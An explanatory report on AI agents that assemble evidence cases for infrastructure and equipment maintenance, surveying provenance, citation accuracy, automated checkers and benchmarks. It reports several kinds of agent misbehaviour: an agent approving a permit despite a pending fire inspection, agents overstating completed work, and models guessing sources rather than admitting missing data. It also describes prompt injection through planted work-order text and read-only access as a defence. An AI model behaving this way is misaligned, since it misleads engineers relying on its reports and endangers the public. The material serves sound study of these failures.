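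The case also has to show what information is missing. Condition Insight can label a whole asset "Not Enough Data". Raj's system looks for specific gaps. If an asset has failed at least twice in the same way and fewer than half of those failures have a reliable cause, it writes a question for technicians and suggests who should answer, usually the person who worked on most of the jobs.

A missing record is harder for an agent to notice. The file on P-204 has no alignment measurement from August. The agent could report that gap only if it had some basis for expecting a measurement, such as a rule that one must be recorded at the end of every realignment.

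### What IBM measured

IBM ran Condition Insight on about 1,500 assets in 16 classes at 14 sites. The system classified a substantial portion of them as "Not Enough Data", which is cautious but gives the engineer little help on assets with sparse records.

Maintenance practitioners told the developers that collecting the evidence on one asset takes about 20 to 30 minutes. They spend about 5 minutes in the maintenance management system, 10 in the building's control system and 10 to 15 in other tools. Condition Insight produces its summary in 15 to 30 seconds. For all 1,500 assets, collecting the evidence by hand would take 500 to 750 hours, compared with 6 to 13 hours of computing. The manual times are estimates from conversations, and the computing times don't include the time an engineer needs to check the case.

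O'Donncha and colleagues also tested how much each part of the design contributes by comparing the full system with versions that had a simpler prompt, a smaller packet or no packet.

| What the model received | Unsupported claims | Specific statements | Label agrees with rules | Insights per asset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw records, simple prompt | 21.4% | 20% | 68% | 5.0 |
| Work orders and asset details in a packet, simple prompt | 0.7% | 64% | 68% | 4.9 |
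| Full packet, simple prompt | 0.3% | 66% | 70% | 4.9 |
| Work orders and asset details in a packet, constrained prompt | 0.2% | 68% | 89% | 3.2 |
| Full packet, constrained prompt | 0.8% | 71% | 91% | 3.3 |

The table in an earlier preprint gave 0.2% and 89% for the full system, the same figures as in the row above, although the text gave 0.8% and 91%. In the published version, both the table and the text give 0.8% and 91%.

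The packet had by far the largest effect on unsupported claims, while the constrained prompt mainly improved agreement with the rules. Combining the full packet with the constrained prompt produced slightly more unsupported claims than the other versions with a packet, but all of those rates were below 1%.

Two language models graded the statements, and the figures come from the stricter one, Claude Sonnet 4, rather than GPT-4.1. It scored each statement from 1 to 3 for how well the evidence supported it. Only a score of 1 counted as unsupported, so a statement that went partly beyond the evidence could score 2 and pass. The unsupported claim about the strengthening plates in the specimen bridge case could well have scored 2.

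The graders compared statements with the packet and did not examine the machine. If the software had missed the jump in the pump's vibration, the statement "vibration is normal" would have counted as supported. The definition may also make the version without a packet look worse than it is, because a true statement from the raw records could count as unsupported if the packet left that fact out.

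The constrained prompt contains the criteria behind the rules, so the 91% agreement shows how reliably the model applies criteria it has been given, not whether those criteria pick out the assets that need attention. O'Donncha and colleagues report that practitioners overrode the system mainly because of local knowledge or planned changes, but they give no count. They also did not measure the outcome of any maintenance decision, so the study cannot show whether the cases led to better repairs or fewer failures.

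### Keeping the records in a knowledge graph

Condition Insight assembles a packet for each asset. Other designs store the records in a knowledge graph, a database in which labelled links join related items. For the specimen bridge, one link might join girder 3 to the corrosion at its east bearing, and another might join the girder to the plates a crew fitted in 2023. An agent that started from the corrosion could follow these two links to the plates, even though the work order for the plates didn't mention corrosion.

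*Multi-Modal Multi-Agent System for Bridge Operation and Maintenance* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2026) builds a graph of this kind from past inspection reports. A language model reads each passage and extracts pairs of items and the relation between them. The items fall into four layers: parts of the bridge, defects, hazards such as floods, and repairs. Each item and link has a date, so the agent can follow how a defect developed. To make a recommendation, the agent finds the items closest in meaning to its current findings and follows their links for a set number of steps.

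The system also has diagnostic tools, including one that identifies damage in photographs, and it asks the user for any missing input. In tests it ran the right tool successfully for 85% of simple instructions, but for only 58% of those that needed its vehicle-load tool. Its explanations of the tools' results closely resembled those written by experts. Neither result shows whether its maintenance advice is sound. A graph made from old reports also contains their errors, such as the inflated condition ratings at Fern Hollow.

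A graph can still make the agent more accurate, because the database does the counting and follows the links. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) tested this on 139 maintenance questions. GPT-4 had answered 65% correctly when it worked from documents, and its errors included invented equipment names and miscounted events. When the model only had to write a database query and the graph computed the answer, the score rose to 82–83%. Both researchers work for the company behind the graph database in the test. The queries could not answer questions that needed a forecast from sensor data.

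When the graph lacks a fact, such as the ways an electric motor can fail, the system has a language model add it and tags the new entry as coming from the model. The tag has to appear in the case as well, or the engineer could mistake the model's general knowledge for the plant's own records.

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, say that building the graph takes more work than any other part of putting such an agent into a process plant. Staff have to collect diagrams, operating limits and lists of known faults, and people must review what software extracts from the safety-critical documents.

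### Running the calculations in code

Some claims need an engineering calculation, and language models can produce a plausible number without doing one. Zhou and Patel's agent avoids this by writing short programs and running them on the work orders. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to calculating the probability that part of a structure will fail.

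Engineers often express that probability as a reliability index:

β = −Φ⁻¹(probability of failure)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, and a higher index means a safer structure. An index of 2 corresponds to a 2.3% chance of failure and an index of 3 to about 0.13%.

The user describes the problem in ordinary language. In one example, a slender steel column fails if the load on it exceeds π²EI/L², where E is the steel's stiffness, I depends on the shape of the cross-section and L is the column's length. The language model turns the description into a list of uncertain quantities and a condition for failure, chooses a type of method and writes code that calls a tested solver. An ordinary program runs the code and extracts the results, and the model explains them. For the column, the system calculated a failure probability of 0.39%, close to the reference value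 of 0.40%.

Across 20 problems, the median error in the failure probability was 3.8% when the model ran code and 76.6% when it answered directly. One direct answer referred to running a simulation, which the model could not do. This was a fairly small open model with its reasoning mode switched off, so a stronger model might do better without code.

The calculations can still go wrong before the solver starts. For a bridge girder, the system reported a reliability index of 3.03 when the reference value was 2.00, which made failure look about 19 times less likely than it was. The model had chosen a method that treats the boundary between safety and failure as flat, but this girder's boundary was strongly curved. The code ran without an error, but the model's direct answer would have been closer to the reference value.

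The system pauses at up to four points for the user to supply missing information, confirm the type of method, pick a specific method if the type is an advanced one, and accept or decline a more refined calculation. The refined calculation could have exposed the error in the girder's result. But Jeon and colleagues designed the system for people without expertise in reliability analysis, who may not recognise when they need the refinement.

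### Read access and no authority to act

An agent that builds cases needs to read widely but does not need to change anything. Condition Insight gives advice and triggers no actions. In Raj's system, 12 of the 13 tools available to an agent only read data. The other records a technician's answer as a proposed fact, which stays unverified until a person approves it.

This restriction keeps an agent's mistakes out of the evidence. If an agent could edit the maintenance records, it could enter a wrong guess about P-204, and the next case could cite that guess as evidence. PG&E had a similar problem when its database listed a welded pipe as seamless and that entry became the accepted description.

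Agents also sometimes act against evidence they have just read. In one simulation in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026), an agent opened the records for a building permit and found that a fire-safety inspection was still pending. When a simulated user pressed it to hurry, it approved the permit for closure anyway. Across 12 agents and more than a thousand scenarios designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, graders judged an average of 47.1% of runs unsafe. An agent that could only recommend closure would have made the same error, but a person could have rejected the recommendation.

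An attacker could manipulate the agent through the records themselves, for example by planting a sentence in a work order that the model would treat as an instruction. Vyas and colleagues consider this a credible threat once a model reads plant documents. A manipulated agent with only read access can produce a misleading case, but it cannot shut down the pump.

Vyas and colleagues apply the same separation to faster decisions, where an agent suggests how a process plant should recover from a fault. Separate software checks every suggestion before it takes effect. A simple check can confirm that a valve exists and that the plant's rules allow the new setting. Only a simulation can show that a cooling system already at its limit could never reach the proposed temperature. If the software rejects the suggestion, it returns the reason and the model tries again. After a set number of failures,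 a conventional safety procedure takes over. The system logs each suggestion with the information behind it, the result of the check and what happened next.

In that design, software can approve an action on its own. For the pump, the engineer must approve any action, so the separation protects the plant only if the engineer reads the case before accepting it.

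## How is each claim tied to its evidence and checked?

In the case on pump P-204, an agent might write that the vibration reached 4.0 mm/s in September and link the claim to the sensor system. If the link opens the pump's whole sensor history, the engineer must search thousands of readings to check one number. A useful link opens the exact reading, passage or part of an image. It also gives the record's date and version, and lists each step from the record to the claim, such as averaging a month of readings.

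The engineer also needs to know a figure's status, such as whether it is a target or a test result. *AI as Consumer and Participant* (Ji, 2026) examines a sample engineering model in which a vehicle must stop from 100 km/h within 10 metres on a poor road. That requires a deceleration of about 3.9 g, more than tyres can achieve on any surface. The model does not show where the 10-metre figure came from or what its status is. Ji argues that the record should hold each value's origin, status and any open assumptions. Fern Hollow's load rating did not label its asphalt figure in this way.

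*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard set of fields for each AI-written safety statement about a medical device. The fields include the source document and its version, the reasoning, the assumptions, any doubts, the reviewer's decision and later changes. If an operator recorded similar fields for each claim, software could find every claim that relied on P-204's vibration sensor when a technician found that the sensor was faulty. Gangopadhyay and colleagues have not yet tested their design.

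### Recording where evidence came from

PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, gives software a common way to record provenance. It describes three kinds of thing. An entity is an item such as a document, a photograph or a reading. An activity, such as an inspection or a calculation, uses or produces entities. An agent is whoever or whatever is responsible for an activity, so in PROV the word covers people and organisations as well as software.

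One claim in the specimen bridge case is that the girder's web has lost 38% of its thickness. In PROV, the claim is an entity, and the AI agent's calculation is the activity that generated it. The calculation used two other entities, the 0.31-inch measurement and the 0.50-inch original thickness. The inspection of 12 May 2026 generated the measurement, and a named inspector was responsible for it. The original thickness came from the 2017 load rating. An engineer who follows these links finds that the 0.31 inches is a recent measurement and the 0.50 inches is a design figure.

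Such links would also let software treat the copied descriptions at Oroville as one source, but only if someone had recorded the copying.

### From evidence to conclusion

Provenance does not show whether a record justifies the conclusion an agent draws from it. Safety engineers address this with an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is fit for its purpose. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts as a claim that is either true or false, the evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. One notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence, is named after these parts.

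In the specimen, the claim was that the bridge could stay open to all traffic, the evidence was the 2023 work order, and the argument was that the strengthening plates made up for the lost steel. Writing out the argument would have exposed two unsupported assumptions about where the plates sit and how strong they are.

Assurance cases can also include defeaters, which are recorded reasons why a claim might fail. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a new calculation showing that the girder cannot carry legal trucks even with the plates. An undercutting defeater, such as the inspector's silence about the plates, weakens the argument without showing that the claim is false. The agent listed that silence only as a gap. If the agent had recorded it as a defeater, it would have appeared beside the claim it weakened, with a note of what would resolve the doubt.

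A structured case can still be hard to review. According to Yu and colleagues, the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 documents. With that much material, reviewers may focus on the presentation and neglect the reasoning.

### Four ways the evidence can fail

**The source does not exist.** An agent might cite a work order that nobody issued. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that 3% to 13% of the web addresses cited by ten AI systems had probably never existed. A broken address was counted as invented, rather than dead, if a web archive had never saved a copy. When three models could run such a check on their own answers, the share of broken links fell below 1%. A smaller model ran the check but kept proposing addresses that it had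 flagged.

An operator can look up a work order number in its own database, but a failed search does not prove that the source is invented. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) reports that 2,854 of 27,949 legal citations from court briefs were missing from an open database, mostly because they referred to paid databases. An operator's search would similarly miss paper drawings kept in a regional office.

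**The source exists but does not support the claim.** The work order for the bridge's plates is genuine, so it would pass any check that the source exists. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of court matters involving AI errors, where 933 of the 2,203 matters involved a real authority cited for something it did not support. To catch this fault, a person or program has to read the source and compare it with the claim.

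**A cited source can be out of date.** *Edge-Based Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Autonomous FHWA Bridge Inspection Compliance* (Darji and Darji, 2026) describes an agent that checks US bridge records against a federal coding guide. The guide dates from 1995, according to the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), and the Federal Register (2022) announced new specifications to replace it. The old guide suited the 2023 records in the test because states could submit data under it until March 2025. For a bridge inspected under the new specifications, the agent could cite the correct item from the old guide even though that guide doesn't apply.

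Darji and Darji report that 480 of the 481 violations the agent flagged in Delaware had correct citations. A citation counted as correct if it gave the right item number, so the score would not reveal an outdated guide or a mistake in the bridge data. They classed 483 of Delaware's 874 bridges (55%) as structurally deficient but gave a national figure of about 7%. Such a large gap suggests that something was wrong with the Delaware labels.

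**An agent can miss the decisive source.** An agent at Oroville could have accurately cited the 2005 memo about the bedrock but left out the attached borehole logs. *TaxoBench* (2026) measured a similar fault in AI research agents by comparing the papers they found with those that experts had cited. The best of seven agents found 21% of the experts' papers. In a retest, newer agents reached at most 25%, mainly by listing more papers, which made their lists less accurate. An operator's files are easier to search than the scientific literature, so an agent searching them may do better, but its report would not show how much it had missed.

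### Scoring a ten-claim case

Researchers usually score citations with two measures, which *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) traces to work by Gao and colleagues in 2023:

citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

citation recall = claims that their citations fully support / all claims

Under the scoring instructions in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a citation counts towards precision if it supports some key points of the claim, and a claim that needs a citation but has none counts as a failure of recall.

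The table applies these rules to an invented case on P-204.

| Claim | Citations | Citations that support it | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The sensor's vibration reading rose to 4.0 mm/s in September | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 2. The readings had been steady for seven months | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 3. A crew greased a noisy bearing in March | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 4. A crew realigned the coupling in August | 1 | 1 | Yes |
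| 5. Crews did nine jobs on the pump in two years | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 6. The pump has no active alerts | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 7. The failure table lists bearing wear | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 8. The bearing is worn | 2 | 2 | No |
| 9. The August realignment met its tolerance | 2 | 0 | No |
| 10. The pump can run safely until December | 0 | 0 | No |
| **Total** | **12** | **9** | **7 of 10** |

Precision is 9/12, or 75%, and recall is 7/10, or 70%. Claim 5 has one good citation and one to a work order for another pump, so it lowers precision but not recall. Claim 8 lowers recall but not precision, because the noise in March and the higher vibration both suggest wear but together do not establish it.

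Suppose that in September a technician measured the vibration with a handheld instrument, got 2.2 mm/s and filed the result under the pump's other name, CWP2. That reading suggests the sensor is faulty and the pump is fine. The agent did not find the reading, but precision and recall stay the same because both measures cover only what the case contains.

The agent could raise both measures to 100% by dropping claims 8 to 10 and the stray citation, but the handheld reading would still be missing.

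Detecting omissions requires a list of what the case should have contained. Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose measuring coverage, the share of items on an expert's list that the system finds. If an engineer listed five important records on P-204 and the case used four of them, coverage would be 80%. The expert may also forget something, and writing a list for every asset would take much of the time the agent saves. Coverage is therefore more practical for testing an agent on a sample of assets than for checking every case.

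### How accurate are citations now?

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a set of documents and a language model then writes an answer from the results. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested commercial legal research tools of this kind on more than 200 questions. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, meaning that an answer contained wrong information or falsely stated that a source supported it.

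*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight combinations of search method and language model. With the best combination, keyword search and GPT-5, 8% of answers about a national civil code and 20% of answers about EU data protection law contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim. With the worst combinations, which used a small open model, nearly half did. The studies used different questions and definitions, so the figures do not measure progress since 2024.

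Even a low error rate per claim adds up over a long answer. On data protection law, only about 1.5% of the best system's claims were faulty, but it made about 18 claims per answer. If each of n claims has an independent chance p of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1.5% and n = 18, this gives 24%, close to the 20% that Das and colleagues observed. If a case has ten claims and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the case would contain at least one error about 10% of the time.

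Agents that search the web to write long reports have done worse. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models. For the 11 leading commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the stated facts only 39% to 77% of the time. An engineer who opened a link and skimmed the page could easily miss that it didn't support the claim. The scoring method applied a citation at the end of a passage to the uncited sentences before it, which may have lowered some scores. Developers have since released stronger models.

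More searching made the citations less accurate. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, factual support fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. The links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers suspect that the models confused facts from different sources as they gathered more material.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced such errors inside three open-source research systems, in which several AI agents pass notes to one another. Citation recall in the three systems was 59%, 29% and 7%. Components that handled one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of the sentences or extracts tested. In one system, a component that summarised several documents together made mistakes in 62% of its sentences.

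Hirsch and colleagues then gave that system's final writer original extracts instead of another agent's notes. On a larger set of questions, recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. An asset agent could likewise extract facts from each work order separately and keep the original words beside them.

### Checking claims automatically

Condition Insight's rule check covers only an asset's overall label, so an operator also needs a way to check individual claims. In Hirsch and colleagues' method, a language model first looks for every passage in the input that supports a sentence. If the passages do not fully support it, the checker classifies the sentence as a hallucination. Otherwise, the checker sets aside the passages without citations and tests whether the remaining ones still fully support the sentence. Finally, it tests whether the sentence carries the citations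 it needs.

Graduate students did the same task on 50 sentences, and the checker agreed with their final verdict on 76% of them. An operator could use a checker like this to choose which claims an engineer reads first, but it would make too many mistakes to approve claims on its own.

A second model can also catch errors. Demir tested this with 5,314 passages from court opinions, in which a model had to choose the statement that described what an earlier case had decided. In 1,670 of them, Demir replaced the correct statement with a wrong one, so the right answer was "none of these". Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong statement in 18.4% of the passages held back for the final test. When Demir accepted its answer only if a second, much cheaper model agreed, the error rate fell to 9.4%. But unnecessary reviews, where a person had to check a passage although the correct statement was available,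 rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on k, the cost of a wrong citation relative to an unnecessary review. For every 100 passages, the total costs are:

one model: 18.4k + 3.0

two models: 9.4k + 12.7

Two models are the better choice when k is above about 1.08. In a bridge case, k would be far higher because a wrong citation could help keep an unsafe bridge open. But the two models still agreed on a wrong source in about one passage in eleven.

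Language models can also review the argument. Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on assurance cases and found that they could identify and describe some weaknesses. But the models also invented problems and gave comments too general to be useful, so Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still necessary. All four models are much older than today's best.

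A checker may be especially likely to miss a problem when another tool reports that there is none. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to find security flaws in computer code and gave them notes, some of them false, from an analysis program. False notes that a necessary safeguard was present reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False notes that a safeguard was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models looked for the safeguard and found it.

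In maintenance, this would make "no faults found" a riskier input than an alarm. The wind-turbine gearbox with the distorted vibration signal had received that result. Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help in Liu and Gao's tests. Checking each note in a separate step and then showing the model which notes were false raised accuracy by 12 points for one model. For another, the gain was about half as large and not statistically significant.

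### Finding what the case left out

One way to address omissions is to give the agent a list of searches it must make. For a bridge, the list might include the last two inspection reports with their attachments, the current load rating, every repair since that rating, the drawings and the plan of fracture-critical parts. The agent should mark each item as found, searched for without success, or not searched for, and record the names and dates it used in each search. An engineer could then see that the agent had looked for P-204 but not for CWP2.

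*Auditable LLM Autonomy for Operational Decision-Making* (Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou, 2026) distinguishes a complete record of a decision from a sufficient one. A complete record lets someone reconstruct what the system consulted and did. A sufficient record also shows that the evidence was good enough to support the decision at the time. An agent could complete every search on its list and still have too little evidence to justify keeping a bridge open. The list may also omit searches that its writers didn't think to include.

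A second agent can look beyond the list by arguing for a different explanation. If the first agent blames P-204's bearing, the second could argue that the sensor is faulty and look for handheld readings, earlier sensor replacements and signs that the motor was running normally. It needs to search the original records, because the first agent's evidence packet would leave out whatever that agent missed. Gangopadhyay and colleagues found several systems in which one model challenges another's work, but their developers had tested many of them on only a few examples.

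The engineer should see what such a search finds. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) points out possible omissions as well as unsupported claims in summaries of witness testimony. A maintenance agent could likewise list relevant records that it found but did not use.

The agent also needs to be able to answer "not enough data" for a single claim. Models often answer anyway. When Demir removed the correct source, six ordinary language models picked a wrong one in 38% to 86% of cases, even though "none of these" was an option. Jev, a model designed to give a probability for each option, picked a wrong source in 30% of cases, but it also answered "none of these" in 26% of cases where the correct source was present. Demir attributes the problem partly to training and tests that reward guessing more than admitting uncertainty.

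An operator can rely less on the model's judgment by setting the minimum evidence required for important claims. For example, software could reject any claim that a corroded girder is strong enough unless the file contains a recent thickness measurement. The case would then show "not enough data" and list the missing measurement.

### When the source itself is false

A link shows where a claim came from, but the source itself may contain errors, as PG&E's pipe database did. People can also falsify records or plant text in them. Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou warn that attackers may alter the evidence store or the log of the agent's work, so both need protection.

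Provenance can help an operator detect changes made to a record after it entered the system, but showing that the record was right to begin with requires independent evidence, such as the handheld reading on P-204.

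## How well do these systems perform in tests and in service?

Checking each citation shows whether a case matches its records, but not whether the agent did the job it was given. Researchers test task performance by giving an agent a set of records and a task with a known answer. A few operators and engineering companies have begun to use or try related tools, but they have published much less about their results than researchers have.

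### Tasks on industrial equipment

*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) sets agents 141 tasks about a data centre's cooling equipment. The agents can search 2.3 million sensor readings from four chillers and two air-handling units, about 4,200 work orders covering 11 years, and 53 entries from failure modes and effects analyses. Reliability engineers helped develop the tasks over 18 months. Forty-two of the tasks require an agent to combine several kinds of record or analysis.

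One task is to forecast how much energy Chiller 9 will use in the week of 27 April 2020. The chiller was not running from 20 to 25 April, so its power reading was zero. The correct answer is therefore that there is not enough data for a forecast, and an agent that produces a number fails.

Each task comes with an expert's description of a good response. A language model compares the agent's work with that description and judges whether the agent completed the task, retrieved the right data and verified the result. The researchers chose this model after comparing several models' judgments with those of four experts on 40 tasks.

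The best agent, which used GPT-4.1 and chose each step after seeing the result of the last one, completed 65% of the tasks. Its score fell to 38% when it had to plan all the steps in advance. Llama 4 Maverick's score rose from 59% to 66% when the specialised agents under its control could ask it to clarify their instructions.

In 881 recorded runs, the researchers' software found 122 cases in which an agent overstated what it had completed. An engineer can deal with a missing record if the agent reports that it is missing. But if the agent can't find the August alignment record for pump P-204 and still reports that it has checked the alignment, the engineer has no reason to look.

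Performance also depended heavily on the equipment. The agents were nearly perfect on 42 further tasks drawn from a maintenance system in live use, but completed only 4 of 15 tasks (26.7%) about compressors in metro trains. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 52%, but even its upper end is well below the score on the live system.

Those models are now old. *PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 99 tasks involving eight kinds of equipment, including bearings, gearboxes, aircraft engines and batteries. Typical tasks are classifying a fault or predicting how long a part will last. The agent has tools that run published engineering calculations, and it passes a task only if its answer meets every check. The strongest system, which ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 80.8% of the tasks.

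Most of the failures occurred because agents used suitable tools in the wrong order or stopped too soon. Agents also scored 21.3 percentage points lower when they had to find the relevant dataset themselves. The lower score is more relevant to an asset case, because finding the records is much of the work.

Two features of the test make the agents look more capable than they are. Experts revised or rejected any task that the available tools could not solve, so the test barely measures whether an agent recognises that it cannot answer. For some tasks, the answer key comes from the same algorithms that the agent can run, so an agent can match the key even where the algorithm gives the wrong result for the machine.

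Neither test covers the large transformers that electricity networks depend on. *Synthetic Scenario Generation for Evaluation of Industry 4.0 Agents* (Kumar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) adds a transformer to AssetOpsBench, with tools for interpreting the gases dissolved in its oil, its winding temperature and its load. The researchers' software also writes new tasks, and can include some with missing records or invalid asset names. They have scored the quality of these tasks, but not yet how well agents do on them.

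### Do good scores carry over to new equipment?

Operators want to know how an agent will perform on their own equipment, which no public test contains. A competition based on AssetOpsBench gave some evidence on this. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports that 149 teams registered and 11 completed both parts, one on improving how the agent planned its work and the other on improving how it carried out a fixed plan. All teams used the same older model, Llama 3 70B.

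Teams could see their scores on 11 public tasks. The organisers then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden tasks about unfamiliar kinds of equipment. They compared the two team rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders match and about 0 if they are unrelated.

For planning, the correlation was 0.69 across 20 teams, so the public ranking was a fair guide. The average score still fell from 54% to 43%. For execution, the correlation was −0.13 across 13 teams. The public leader dropped from 72.7% to 45.5%, equivalent to a fall from 8 of 11 tasks to 5, while two teams in the middle rose from 5 tasks to 7.

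The comparison covers only 13 teams, so it is weak evidence that public scores are useless. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.64 to 0.45 for the execution correlation. Even the top of that range is a modest correlation, so an operator that bought the public winner would have had little reason to expect it to be the best agent for its own machines.

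The winner also depended on how the organisers calculated the scores. One component was supposed to count for 10% of the total, but it ran from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100, so it had almost no effect. Putting it on the same scale would have swapped the top two teams. The organisers tried 80 combinations of scaling and weights, and the official winner came first in 44% of them.

A very high score can also mean that someone has built a system around the test. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, whose graph database raised GPT-4's score on AssetOpsBench, also wrote a version with no language model. It got 137 of 139 questions right (99%) because they had written rules for the kinds of question in the test. For 53 of the questions, the program supplied stored engineering knowledge without using the asset's records. They say the result is specific to this benchmark and a new one would need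 new rules.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes ranking agents partly by how well their results hold up when the test changes:

score = α × average result − β × variation in rank across changed tests − γ × spread of results between tasks

The changed tests would cover other equipment and reworded questions. One rewording changes "Chiller 6" to "Unit-CHX-06", and another adds irrelevant details. An agent that passed only with the original name would have trouble with a pump listed as P-204 in one database and CWP2 in another. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues have not yet set the weights α, β and γ or run the experiment.

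### Comparing power equipment

Electricity companies rarely publish their maintenance records. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) therefore generated synthetic records for *PowerBench*, covering 761 devices of 100 types. The records include two years of hourly readings and 24,939 documents, such as inspection and fault reports. An agent has to answer 300 questions from this material, with at most 50 tool calls and 300 seconds per question.

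The agent must answer three kinds of question. For the first, it works out what happened to a device after an inspection by finding the report, choosing the relevant measurements and analysing the later readings. For the second, it applies a rule again, using the operating conditions described in a fault report. For the third, it identifies which of several devices deviates most from normal. An answer often has several fields, and the agent gets credit only if every field is correct.

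| Model | Readings after an inspection | Reapplying a rule | Comparing devices | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.0% | 88.9% | 48.7% | 74.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 80.0% | 96.7% | 13.3% | 63.3% |
| Doubao-Seed-Evolving | 86.7% | 91.1% | 0.0% | 59.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.0% | 88.9% | 0.7% | 46.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 48.3% | 85.6% | 2.7% | 45.5% |

Several models handle a single device well, but nearly all failed at comparing devices, which operators must do when deciding which transformers to repair first. The all-or-nothing scoring makes the results look somewhat worse than they are, since GPT-5.6-Sol got 74% of the individual fields right in the comparisons. But a single wrong field can put the devices in the wrong order.

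Search was only part of the problem. Kimi-K3 answered only 2.7% of the comparisons correctly, even though it read 68% of the evidence it needed, more than GLM-5.3 did, and almost all its tool calls worked. Wang and colleagues conclude that such models fail when they analyse each device and combine the results. A designer could give that step to ordinary code, as Condition Insight does when it summarises sensor readings. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models than any in the table.

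The synthetic records are also tidier than real ones. The software writes each fault report from the same rules and readings that the agent will search, so the report agrees with the data. An agent would not encounter errors such as a welded pipe that the database lists as seamless, or a memo that contradicts its own attachments. The researchers warn against treating the scores as the accuracy a utility could expect.

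### The claim of guaranteed citations

Darji and Darji write that their bridge-record agent's step-by-step method "guarantees citation accuracy", but one of the agent's 481 citations in Delaware was wrong.

That error already rules out a guarantee. In Texas all 100 citations were correct, but such a run is compatible with an imperfect system. If each citation has a chance p of being wrong, the chance of 100 correct ones in a row is:

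(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

This equals 5% when p is about 3%, so an agent with a true error rate of nearly 3% would still get a perfect score about one time in 20. The larger Delaware sample gives a tighter upper limit on the error rate, about 1%, if its bridges are typical.

Darji and Darji cite figures that count more than 46,000 US bridges as structurally deficient. If the agent made errors at the same rate as in Delaware, it would give about 96 of these bridges a wrong citation. At an error rate of 1%, it would give about 460 a wrong citation. The agent also missed 2 of the 483 bridges labelled deficient in Delaware, and at that rate it would miss about 190 nationally.

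The task was also much easier than one might assume from the scores. In the test, a bridge is structurally deficient if its deck, superstructure, substructure or culvert is rated 4 or below. The agent's database tool checks this and marks a low rating as "NON-COMPLIANT" before the model reads it. A conventional program that applies the same rule scored 100%.

The Delaware answer key came from the same formula, so the agent's high score there doesn't show whether the labels are correct. The Texas key came from a federal database, which makes it a better check, but the task was still to find the lowest rating and compare it with 4.

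The agent would have flagged the Fern Hollow bridge, but it could not have detected that the rating was too high, because it reads the ratings and not the photographs or measurements behind them. The test therefore supports using the agent for clerical checks, but the conventional program was at least as accurate at these. A language model would be more useful for inspectors' written remarks, which this test did not cover.

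### Work without an answer key

Much of an engineer's work has no answer that software can check. Epoch AI, a research group, has people grade AI models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) argue in *We tried to automate Epoch* that these tasks are more realistic than most benchmarks because the model must gather context and use tools. In October, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average.

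In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. On every task, all six models fell short of the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

Epoch reports that two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. Of its reported results, this is the closest to asset work because it concerns a physical facility. In research tasks, the models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings.

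That weakness would matter in a maintenance case. A case on the Interstate 40 bridge could contain many accurate pages about paint, drainage and bearings, mention the cracked beam in one line near the end, and still score high on both citation precision and recall. The models also ranked their own work above better work by people, so an operator should be wary of using a similar model to decide whether the agent's case or an engineer's is stronger.

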